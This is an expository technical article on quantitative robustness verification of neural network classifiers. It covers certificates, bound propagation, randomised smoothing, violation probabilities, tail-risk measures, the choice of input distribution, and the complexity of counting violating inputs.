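# Measuring robustness outside the certified region: how far a property holds where a neural network is not robust

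## What a robustness certificate says and what it leaves open

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. Small changes to the input can change the label, even when no human viewer would notice them. A verifier is a program that takes an input and a set of altered versions of it, and tries to prove that the network returns the same label for every version in the set. A successful proof is called a robustness certificate. The certificate applies only to the inputs it covers, and those left out can be nearly all inputs. Among the inputs left out, one in a billion may fail, or almost all may. Quantitative verification tries to determine how many fail, using methods that range from exact counts through guaranteed bounds to statistical estimates.

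The set of altered inputs, called the perturbation region, usually contains everything within a fixed distance of the original input. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists the common ways to measure that distance. The L0 norm counts how many input values changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. An L∞ region is a box in which each input value can change independently by up to the radius. For images, a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value move by up to two brightness steps out of 255. A region can also be defined by what causes the inputs to change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks whose regions include images from a camera that shifts by a hundredth of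 a millimetre, and the smallest box around the numerical encodings of a sentence's rewordings.

A property is a condition on the network's output, usually that the label stays the same. Each input either satisfies or violates it, and an input in the perturbation region that violates the property is a counterexample.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, and computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The property is that the output is at most 1.5. The original input is (0, 0), which gives 0, and the perturbation region is the whole square of allowed inputs. The input (1, 0.4) gives 1.4, which satisfies the property. The input (1, 1) gives 2, so it is a counterexample.

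### Three verdicts

A verifier returns "proved" for a region when it has shown that no counterexample exists, "refuted" when it has found one, and "undecided" otherwise, including when it times out or crashes. In the yearly competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns none for an undecided case, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

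Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a proof depends on the verifier's code being correct, and verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 NeuralSAT results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers caution that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most images with known counterexamples. The competition's organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

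A smaller complication is that many verification algorithms model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in floating point. The two can disagree very close to the boundary of a property. The organisers now require every counterexample to lie strictly inside the stated region. If the counterexample's output satisfies the violation condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof.

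### How bound propagation yields a proof

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation. The verifier starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value a neuron can take. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the simplest version, which uses plain intervals. At a linear layer, the upper bound on a neuron combines the upper end of every input that has a positive weight with the lower end of every input that has a negative weight. The lower bound does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero. At the output, the verifier bounds the difference between the original label's score and each rival's. If every lower bound is above zero, no input in the region can change the label.

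In the two-input example, let both inputs range from -0.75 to 0.75. Each ReLU then lies between 0 and 0.75, so their sum lies between 0 and 1.5. These two steps of arithmetic prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the range widens to 0.76, the upper bound becomes 1.52 and the proof fails. In this case a counterexample does exist, at (0.76, 0.76).

When the verdict is "undecided", often no violation exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between -1 and 1. The first layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2, and the next layer adds them, so the output is 2·x1, which lies between -2 and 2. Interval propagation also bounds y1 and y2 between -2 and 2, but it treats them as independent even though they share the same inputs, so it bounds their sum between -4 and 4. If the property is that the output stays below 3, it holds for every input, but the verdict is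 "undecided" because the upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove it.

Linear bound propagation fixes much of this. When the input of a ReLU can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at l to u at u, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Working backwards through the layers, CROWN turns these lines into bounds that are linear in the original inputs. In the example just given, x2 cancels and the bound is exact. A refinement, α-CROWN, tunes the lower slopes to tighten the bounds. The lines still leave a gap around the true function, and these gaps accumulate with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with interval bounds at some intermediate steps in a classifier of handwritten digits. In the deepest network they tested, this changed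 the final bounds by up to 792. The bounds remained valid but were too loose to be of much use in a proof.

A verifier with time left can use branch and bound, which splits the region into cases, for instance by fixing whether one ReLU is on or off, computes bounds for each case, and splits again where the bounds still fail to prove the property. If every case is proved, the whole region is certified. In principle the procedure always gives a definite answer, but robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the number of cases can grow exponentially, and verifiers run out of time.

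Some verifiers produce a candidate counterexample from their simplified model of the network. Meng and colleagues point out that such a candidate may violate the property only in the model. The verifier has to run it through the real network and, if the real output satisfies the property, refine the model and try again. A failed proof shows that a particular method did not succeed within a particular time limit, which is not evidence of a violation.

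### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation works through the inside of the network, and its cost rises with size. Randomised smoothing needs only the ability to run the network many times. It replaces the original classifier with a new one. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network returns most often when every coordinate of x receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability of that top label under the noise. If p exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier keeps the label for every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

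R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. For a given p, the top label's probability falls most when the boundary between it and the other labels is flat and at right angles to the movement. It then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - r/σ), which reaches one half at r = R. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives 1.16. Nobody knows p exactly for a real network, so one estimates it from many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. The certificate then holds at a chosen confidence level.

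The certificate is all-or-nothing, even though its formula contains a probability. The smoothed classifier gives every input within distance R of x the same label, and the certificate gives no information about inputs farther away. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have counterexamples very close to x, and when p = 0.9 it gives a different label to one in ten noisy copies of x. That one-in-ten rate is the original network's violation probability under Gaussian noise, but smoothing uses it only to certify the smoothed classifier.

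### How little of a region a certificate can cover

For the two-input example, the largest square centred on the origin that any verifier can certify has half-width 0.75. Its corner gives exactly 1.5, and any larger square contains a violation. The certified square has an area of 2.25 out of 4, or 56.25% of the perturbation region. The violating inputs form a triangle in one corner of the region, with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125, or 3.125% of the region. The property therefore holds on 96.875% of the region, including 40.625% that lies outside the certified square.

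If the network has 782 more inputs, each between -1 and 1, that don't affect its output, it has 784 in total, as many as the pixels in a 28 × 28 image. The share of violating inputs is still 3.125%. The largest certifiable cube around the origin still has half-width 0.75, but it now fills only 0.75 to the power 784 of the region, or about 10 to the power -98. Even a cube with 99% of the region's half-width would fill only about 0.04% of it. Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels have 3,072 values, so a cube certified at radius 2/255 fills about 10 to the power -1850 of the region at radius 8/255, assuming no value is within 8/255 of its minimum or maximum.

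Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, state the effect as a general limit in which the fraction of the safe region outside the largest safe ball approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. This does not hold for every shape, because the safe region must extend far enough beyond the ball in enough directions, but the network with ignored inputs easily meets that condition. They also describe a second weakness, which appears even in two dimensions. If the original input lies near the edge of the safe region, the certified ball is tiny however large the region is. In the two-input example, moving the centre from the origin to (0.7, 0.7) reduces the half-width of the largest certifiable square from 0.75 to 0.05, even though the network and its violating triangle are unchanged.

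A refutation also doesn't show how much of the region violates the property. Huang and colleagues show that, for a continuous network, every counterexample has a neighbourhood of further counterexamples around it, so the violating set has some volume. That set may be a triangle covering 3.125% of the region, or it may be too small for any sampling to hit. *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) shows two perturbation regions with very different numbers of misclassified inputs. A yes-or-no verifier returns "not robust" for both, and the distance to the nearest counterexample is nearly the same in each. Telling them apart requires the share of the region that violates the property or, if some inputs are likelier than others, the probability of a violation. This measure matters most where inputs arise by chance, because an attacker who can search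 for failures needs only one.

### What current certificates reach

The usual summary is certified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label holds throughout the perturbation region. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to make proofs easier. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column subtracts the certified and timed-out images from the correctly labelled ones. This assumes that only correctly labelled images timed out, which is reasonable because a mislabelled image is already a counterexample.

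| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Correct without perturbation | Certified | Timed out | Correct but refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
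| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

At radius 2/255, the verifier refuted about the same share of images for both networks. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrow one's, but its timeouts more than account for the difference. Using certified accuracy to compare how robust the two networks are would therefore be misleading. Making a network certifiable also lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images, particularly at 8/255, where both networks mislabel more than four in ten.

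Progress on these benchmarks is now slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, on average 0.37 percentage points above the previous best.

Other kinds of certificate give figures of the same order, but for straight-line distance, so comparing them directly with the table would be misleading. Some networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, so a single run yields a certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design up to a billion parameters and reports better results than its predecessors on every measure except CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, where a network from 2022 still leads with 49.0%. On TinyImageNet, the strongest 2025 network in the same comparison labels 41.2% of unaltered images correctly and has certificates for 12.1% at the largest radius. Among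 methods that use smoothing noise, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, and 32.7% at radius 1.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs.

Proving robustness is hard when a few pixels may each change by any amount, because there are so many combinations of pixels to consider. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proved robustness to five-pixel changes for 87.2% of its candidate cases on small fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The strongest earlier tool reached 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

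The share of instances settled in the competition doesn't measure how much of a network's behaviour certificates cover, because the benchmark designers choose the instances. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the main track (3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations), which looks far better than any certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the designers first discarded the images that a basic method could already prove robust. For the vision transformers, they also discarded most images with counterexamples. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Several tools proved most of the 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them, though some of those instances allowed only a single pixel to change.

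In 2021 Huang and colleagues wrote, citing another paper, that more than 90% of the regions around ImageNet images were unsafe for a well-trained ResNet at radius 2/255. That figure is dated and is no guide to the networks in the table. "Unsafe" also meant only that a region contained at least one counterexample. Similarly, when α,β-CROWN refuted robustness for roughly one in five CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, it established that each image's 3,072-dimensional region contains a failing input, but not how many others there are.

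## Choosing what to measure

Before computing how much of a region fails, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, which altered inputs to consider, how likely each one is, and which number to report. These decisions depend on the application, and verification cannot settle them. The assumed likelihoods often affect the result most, but many published figures assume uniform or Gaussian noise where nobody has measured the actual noise.

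### What counts as a violation

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) expresses a property as a function s(x) that is zero or positive when the input x violates the property and negative otherwise. For an image classifier, s(x) is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the original label. For the two-input example, s(x) is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) - 1.5. An output of exactly 1.5 now counts as a violation, which it didn't before, but the inputs that produce it form a line, which has no area. The same form works for properties unrelated to image labels. The paper describes ACAS Xu, a benchmark in which a network gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft and violations correspond to events that cause collisions.

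Webb and colleagues take the "original label" to be the label the network gives the unaltered input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the true label instead and leaves images the network mislabels out of its averages. The choice makes no difference when the network labels the unaltered input correctly. But a network that gives the same wrong label everywhere in a region scores 100% against its own label and 0% against the true one.

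Some label changes do no harm. Huang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that mistakes a car for a truck can still steer around it, so under their definition an input violates the property only if its label falls outside a set of acceptable labels. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) starts from images that show two subjects, where either label is arguably correct and separating them serves no purpose, even with an attacker present. The paper defines relaxed top-k robustness as the counterpart of top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct when the right label is among the k highest-scoring ones. It also defines affinity robustness, which specifies which sets of labels the network must keep apart by a margin and which may lie close together. On several classification problems, certified accuracy was higher for these properties than for ordinary robustness.

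Weakening a property can shrink the violating set but never enlarge it. In the two-input example, raising the limit from 1.5 to 1.75 halves the sides of the violating triangle, and its share of the square falls from 3.125% to 0.78%, even though the network is the same. An assessor should therefore fix the acceptable labels or limits in advance, based on the consequences of each error. Otherwise, the figure will partly reflect how weak the property is.

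A property can also be stricter than "the label stays the same". *PROVEN* (2018) considers the probability that the original label's score beats a rival's by more than a chosen amount. A positive amount adds a safety margin. Lowering the limit does the same in the two-input example, where a limit of 1.25 gives a violating share of 7.03%.

### The violation probability

The input distribution has a density p(x), which is higher where inputs are likelier and zero outside the perturbation region. Webb and colleagues define the violation probability as

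P(violation) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] · p(x) dx,

where 1[s(x) ≥ 0] equals 1 for a violating input and 0 for any other. The integral adds up the probability of everything that violates the property. If all inputs in the region are equally likely, p(x) is one divided by the region's volume, and the result is simply the violating share of that volume. In the two-input example, this is the 3.125% worked out earlier. Probabilistic robustness is one minus the violation probability, or 96.875%. The definition is still current: *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same integral under the name "probabilistic vulnerability".

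A certificate for the whole region means that 1[s(x) ≥ 0] is zero everywhere, so the violation probability is zero whatever the input distribution. Webb and colleagues treat a value of exactly zero as the classical notion of a verified network. The converse, that a probability of zero means there are no violations, needs two conditions. First, the density must be positive throughout the region, because violations where it is zero don't add to the probability. In the two-input example, a uniform distribution over the quarter where both inputs are negative gives a violation probability of zero, even though the triangle of violations still exists. Second, the violating set must have some volume. If the property were that the output stays below 2, the only violation would be the corner (1, 1), and a single point adds nothing to the integral. For a continuous network with positive density, the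 probability can miss only violations where s(x) = 0, because any input with s(x) above zero is surrounded by other violations.

The region in the integral need not be defined by a fixed distance in pixel values. *PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) examines functional perturbations, which transform the whole image, for instance by shifting its colours or geometry. The random quantity may then be a single angle or colour shift instead of thousands of separate pixel changes, which often makes it easier to find evidence for a distribution.

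### How often, how badly and how far away

The violation probability measures how often a property fails. Two networks with the same value can still differ in how badly they fail and in how far the nearest failure is from the original input.

In the two-input example, the worst violation is at (1, 1), where the output exceeds the limit by 0.5. This overshoot falls linearly to zero at the opposite side of the triangle of violating inputs. The average of a linear function over a triangle is the average of its values at the three corners, so the mean overshoot among violating inputs is (0.5 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1/6. The nearest failure is (0.75, 0.75), at an L∞ distance of 0.75 from the origin. The straight-line distance to that point is 1.06 and the L1 distance is 1.5, so a distance is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

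These figures can change independently. Doubling every overshoot would raise the worst one to 1 but leave the violating share and the distance unchanged. Adding a violating square with sides of 0.01 right beside the origin would cut the distance from 0.75 to almost zero but raise the violating share by only 0.0025 percentage points. For this reason, Webb and colleagues find the distance to the nearest counterexample unsatisfying for many applications.

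For a controller that outputs a steering angle or a dose, the size of the overshoot may matter more than its frequency. Size usually matters less for a classifier, because a wider gap between two scores doesn't mean that the wrong label does more harm.

Frequency and distance both depend on the radius, so measuring at only one radius can give a one-sided picture. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting robustness against perturbation size. In one of its examples, a classifier that averages all the input values except the first is accurate but loses its robustness at a small L∞ radius, while a classifier that uses only the first value is less accurate but stays robust at every radius below 1. The violation probability can also be plotted against the radius. For squares centred on the origin in the two-input example, it is zero up to a half-width of 0.75, then 0.2% at 0.8,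 1.4% at 0.9 and 3.125% at 1. A verifier's verdict changes from "proved" to "refuted" at 0.75, even though the violation probability is still close to zero just above that half-width.

### Thresholds

A safety requirement often sets a tolerable failure rate, so the assessor only needs to know whether the network exceeds it. Several definitions compare the violation probability with such a threshold. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, call a network η-robust at an input if the label stays the same with probability at least η. Their definition works for any probability distribution on the region, though they use the uniform one. Huang and colleagues call a network ε-weakened robust if more than 1 - ε of the region receives an acceptable label, measured by volume, or by counting when the inputs are discrete. Zhang,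 Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, write a quantitative property as a triple (I, O, p), which holds if the network maps at least a share p of the input set I, by volume, into the output set O. An ordinary certificate implies the property with p = 1.

Apart from notation, the definitions differ only when the share of inputs that keep their label exactly equals the threshold. The two-input network is η-robust for η = 0.96875 but not ε-weakened robust for ε = 0.03125, because Huang and colleagues require strictly more than 96.875%. The vocabulary is more likely to cause mistakes. Yang and colleagues call η "the confidence of robustness", but it is a share of inputs, not the confidence level of a sampling procedure. A sampling result needs both a share and a confidence level, for example that at least 99% of inputs keep their label, at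 a confidence level of 95%.

One can also fix the tolerance, rather than the radius, and look for the largest radius that meets it. Huang and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. In the two-input example, tolerating a violation rate of 1% extends the half-width around the origin from 0.75 to 0.87.

This largest radius is harder to interpret than a certified one. A certificate for a region also covers every smaller region inside it, but the violating share can fall as the region grows. In the two-input example, a square centred on (0.7, 0.7) with half-width 0.3 contains the whole violating triangle, which makes up 34.7% of the square's area. At half-width 1.7, after cutting off inputs outside the allowed range, the region is the whole input square and the share falls to 3.125%. With a tolerance of 5%, the network therefore fails at 0.3 but passes at 1.7. Anyone who reports a largest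 tolerable radius should also check smaller radii.

### Quantiles and tail averages

The violation probability is the probability that the output exceeds a chosen limit. A quantile suits cases where nobody can name a natural limit in advance, because it starts from a chosen probability and gives the corresponding limit. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines one such measure, θ-robustness, for networks whose quality is measured by mean squared error. Given Gaussian noise of a chosen strength and a probability α, θ is the smallest level that the network's error stays at or below with probability at least 1 - α. A smaller θ means a more robust network.

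A quantile marks where the worst cases begin but not how bad they get. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure familiar from finance, is the average over those worst cases. *PRBench* (2025) gives it in a form that a computer can minimise. For a loss L and a level ρ,

CVaR(ρ) = the minimum over a of a + E[max(L - a, 0)] / (1 - ρ),

where E is the average over the input distribution. When L varies continuously, the best a is the quantile, and the formula gives the average loss in the worst 1 - ρ of cases. For the two-input example, let L be the output and ρ be 0.96875. The minimum is at a = 1.5. Counting inputs below the limit as zero, the average overshoot is 0.0052, and dividing by 0.03125 gives 1/6. The tail average is therefore 1.67.

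| Worst share of inputs | Lowest output among them | Average output among them |
|---|---|---|
| 7.03% | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| 3.125% | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 1% | 1.72 | 1.81 |
| 0.1% | 1.91 | 1.94 |

If the share is 100%, the tail average is the mean output, 0.5. As the share shrinks towards zero, the tail average approaches the worst case, 2. Zhang et al. likewise treat worst-case analysis as a tail risk with a tail probability of 0%.

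A requirement on the tail average is stricter than one on the violation probability. If the worst 5% of inputs average no more than 1.5, then at most 5% can exceed 1.5. The two-input network fails this tail requirement because its worst 5% average 1.58, even though only 3.125% of its inputs exceed 1.5. It would pass if the average covered the worst 7.03% instead. The stricter requirement is worthwhile when larger overshoots do more damage, but it rejects acceptable networks when every violation is equally bad.

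Other measures between the average and the worst case are harder to use. One family, from Rice and colleagues (2021), averages the q-th power of the loss and takes the q-th root, so a larger q gives bad cases more weight. A setting such as q = 100 doesn't tell a reader what the number describes, as "the worst 1%" does. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that the value of such a parameter has no clear relationship to the resulting robustness. When Wang and colleagues computed the measure for a single network on CIFAR-10 and divided it by the standard loss, the result rose from 0.18 at the lowest setting of q to 0.91 at the highest.

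### The choice of input distribution

A uniform distribution is an assumption about the world, like any other distribution. In the two-input example, suppose the noise can only increase an input and is uniform on the quarter of the square where both inputs are positive. The same triangle now makes up 12.5% of the possible inputs, four times the earlier figure. A distribution that puts probability w on the triangle and 1 - w on the rest of the square gives a violation probability of w, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

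The violation probability can change a lot even without such an artificial construction. If each input is still uniform between -1 and 1 but the two are always equal, the property fails whenever both exceed 0.75, which happens 12.5% of the time. If one input is always the negative of the other, the output never exceeds 1 and the property never fails. Other pairings bring the violation probability to just under 25%. Measuring the noise on each input separately would not distinguish these cases. In an image, a change in lighting moves many pixels together, while electronic noise may move each one independently, so the range and spread of single pixels don't determine the distribution.

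Assuming that pixels change independently favours the network, because independent changes largely cancel out. Take a classifier with 3,072 input values, where the gap between two scores is a weighted sum of the inputs and every weight has the same size, w. If each value moves independently and uniformly by up to r in either direction, the gap's standard deviation is 32rw. An attacker who moves every value by r in the most harmful direction changes the gap by 3,072rw, which is 96 standard deviations. Independent noise will almost never come close. Real networks aren't linear, but the calculation helps explain how a network can withstand nearly all random noise in a region but almost no attacks.

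A uniform distribution over a high-dimensional region also puts nearly all its weight on the largest perturbations. As with the certified cubes earlier, shrinking a ball or box to a fraction c of its radius multiplies its volume by c to the power n in n dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, half of all uniform samples lie in the outermost 0.023% of the radius, and only about one in 26 trillion lies within the inner 99%. For an L∞ region of radius 8/255, at least one colour value in practically every sample moves by almost the full 8/255, although the average change is half that. A low violation probability at this radius is therefore evidence about large perturbations made up of many independent changes, and hardly tests small ones. An assessor who expects mostly small perturbations can first draw a size from a distribution that favours small sizes, then draw a perturbation of that size.

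The noise may also depend on the input, in which case each image needs its own distribution. Wang and colleagues mention camera noise that grows in dark parts of an image and motion blur that depends on how fast an object moves, whereas vibration and temperature drift affect every image alike.

Webb and colleagues suggest that the input distribution could also reflect how much damage different violations do. This is convenient for computation, but the result no longer estimates how often the property will fail in use. Accounting for damage in the property or the loss instead avoids this confusion.

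### Searching for an unfavourable distribution

In principle, the assessor chooses a distribution from evidence about the application. Wang and colleagues consider this infeasible in many cases and propose a measure that avoids committing to a single distribution. Non-parametric probabilistic robustness is the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set of admissible distributions:

NPPR(x) = the minimum over ω in the admissible set of P(the label of x + δ is correct), with δ drawn from ω.

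Every admissible ω must stay inside the perturbation region. The minimum is conservative because it can't exceed the value for any distribution in the set.

NPPR depends on which distributions the set contains. If it contains every distribution, one of them puts all its probability on a single counterexample, so NPPR is zero for any image that has one. The measure then provides no more information than a verifier's yes-or-no result. Excluding distributions concentrated on single points doesn't help, because a continuous network's counterexamples are surrounded by others, and a narrow continuous distribution can fit among them. In the two-input example, suppose the admissible distributions are uniform over squares inside the region. If the squares must have sides of at least 1, the worst one is the positive quarter, and NPPR is 87.5%. If the minimum side is 0.5, NPPR drops to 50%.

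Wang and colleagues search a family of Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of K bell-shaped distributions. They freeze the classifier and train a small additional network that takes features of an image and outputs the mixture's weights, centres and spreads. The procedure draws a perturbation from the mixture in 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and squeezes every value into the allowed range. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over images and random draws:

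softplus(score of the true label - highest other score + 1),

where softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. The loss falls as the true label loses its lead, and levels off near zero once a rival is well ahead. Picking one of the K components at random would block the calculation of gradients, so during training a weighted blend of draws from all K replaces the pick. After 50 passes through the training images, the search stops. The estimate is the share of fresh random perturbations that leave the label correct on test images the classifier had labelled correctly.

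The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 16/255, with K = 7 and a mixture that depends on both the image and its true label. The last column shows the share of correctly labelled images that survive AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Searched distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
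| ResNet50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 96.25% | 94.20% | 81.32% | 0.01% |
| VGG16 | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% | 0.00% |

For ResNet18, replacing uniform noise with the searched distribution raises the violation probability from 2.8% to 23.7%. ResNet18 is the most robust of the four networks under uniform noise but only third under the searched distribution, more than ten points behind ResNet50. The gap between the two distributions is wider on TinyImageNet, where ResNet18's robustness falls from 95.17% to 53.20%. The choice of distribution matters less at smaller radii. In a slightly different setup on CIFAR-10, ResNet18's robustness at 4/255 was 99.71% under uniform noise and 96.77% under the searched distribution.

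These results show that uniform noise can be a very favourable assumption, but they don't establish a minimum. A limited search can only overstate the lowest robustness in the full admissible set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and their results suggest that it does so by a lot. A mixture that may depend on the image should do at least as much damage as one that may not, because it can still ignore the image. They prove this for the exact minimum, yet with K = 7, ResNet18 scored 84.17% when the mixture depended on the image and 73.25% when it didn't. Letting the mixture depend on the label alone gave 64.88%, more than 11 points below the setting used for the main results. These numbers contradict the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative values.

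Longer training also lowered the figure. On a small subset of CIFAR-10 with K = 3, it fell from 39% after 100 passes to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500. Searching over full-size perturbations, without the smooth enlargement, reduced the main ResNet18 figure from about 76% to 52%. Wang and colleagues left this variant out of their main experiments because it was unstable, computationally demanding to train and hard to extend to larger images. The 76% figure therefore depends partly on the length and form of the search, and a better search would give a lower figure for the same network.

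The opposite worry is that the search finds distributions no sensor would produce. It uses the classifier's gradients, as many attacks do, and in the main setting it also uses the true label. On CIFAR-10 the searched noise left 76% of ResNet18's labels correct, while a weak attack that takes a single gradient step left 87%. Random draws that do more damage than a deliberate attack, even a weak one, are an odd model of background noise. The method doesn't check distributions against physical measurements, so the assessor still has to decide which are plausible and restrict the family to them.

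The perturbation region is also an assumption. Wang and colleagues tested mild versions of natural corruptions such as motion blur, which needn't stay within 16/255 of the original image. For 16 of the 21 networks, accuracy under motion blur, as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered images, was below the NPPR estimate. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet it was 33.78%, against an estimate of 53.20%, so the estimate should not be treated as a lower bound for blurred images.

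When an assessor knows a few facts about the noise, those facts can define the admissible set. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, considers all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and bounds the highest conditional value-at-risk among them using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. In the two-input example, suppose both inputs have mean zero and the same variance as under uniform noise (1/3), and are uncorrelated. Their sum then has variance 2/3. Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, shows that the sum exceeds 1.5 with probability at most (2/3) / (2/3 + 1.5²), or 22.9%. This is well above the 3.125% for uniform noise, but it holds for every distribution with this mean and covariance, whereas without those facts the only limit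 is 100%.

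## Counting the violating inputs

If a region contains finitely many inputs, a computer can in principle count the violating ones and compute their exact share. The number of possible digital inputs is always finite, but with 32 bits per value there are far too many to go through. Counting becomes realistic when the values are coarse, such as black-and-white pixels or the 8-bit fixed-point numbers that small devices use to save memory and power.

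In one such 8-bit format, numbers go up in steps of 1/16. Each input in the two-input example then has 33 possible values between -1 and 1, so the region contains 1,089 input pairs. The output exceeds 1.5 for 36 of them, or 3.31%, compared with 3.125% by area. Another nine pairs give exactly 1.5, and counting them as violations raises the share to 4.13%. The property therefore has to specify whether an output of exactly 1.5 is allowed, which doesn't affect the share in the continuous version because the boundary line has no area.

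This region is small enough that running the network on all 1,089 points gives the answer. With 22 inputs instead of two, the same grid has about 10³³ points, which is too many to run, so the only option is to reason about the network's structure.

### How hard counting is

Complexity theory groups problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. Whether a counterexample exists is such a question, because running the network on the counterexample confirms it. PP contains questions about whether more than half of all candidates pass some quick check. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many candidates pass. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. No known method solves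 the hard problems of any of these classes quickly in the worst case.

Deciding whether any input violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether the violating share is below a threshold is PP-complete when the inputs can be counted. Their proof starts from majority satisfiability, a known PP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether at least half of all settings of a logical formula's variables make the formula true. The formula is true if all its clauses are true, and a clause is true if at least one of its entries is true. Each entry is a variable or its negation.

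The proof turns the formula into a network whose inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 - x. For a clause with entries l1 to lk, the network computes

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - (l1 + ... + lk)),

which is 1 if any entry is true and 0 otherwise. The first output adds up these values over all m clauses, and the second output is always m - 0.5. The first output is therefore larger only when every clause is true, so the network gives the first label to exactly those settings that satisfy the formula. Asking whether more than half of the inputs receive this label is the majority question again, apart from the difference between "more than half" and "at least half", which an extra variable takes care of. A fast method for the threshold question would therefore solve every problem in PP.

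Computing the share of violating inputs is #P-hard. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove this for networks with binary weights in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* by building the logical gates of a formula out of neurons. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove #P-completeness for ReLU networks. Because NP-completeness alone doesn't imply this, they had to show that the existing NP-completeness proof matches each solution of a formula with exactly one violating input.

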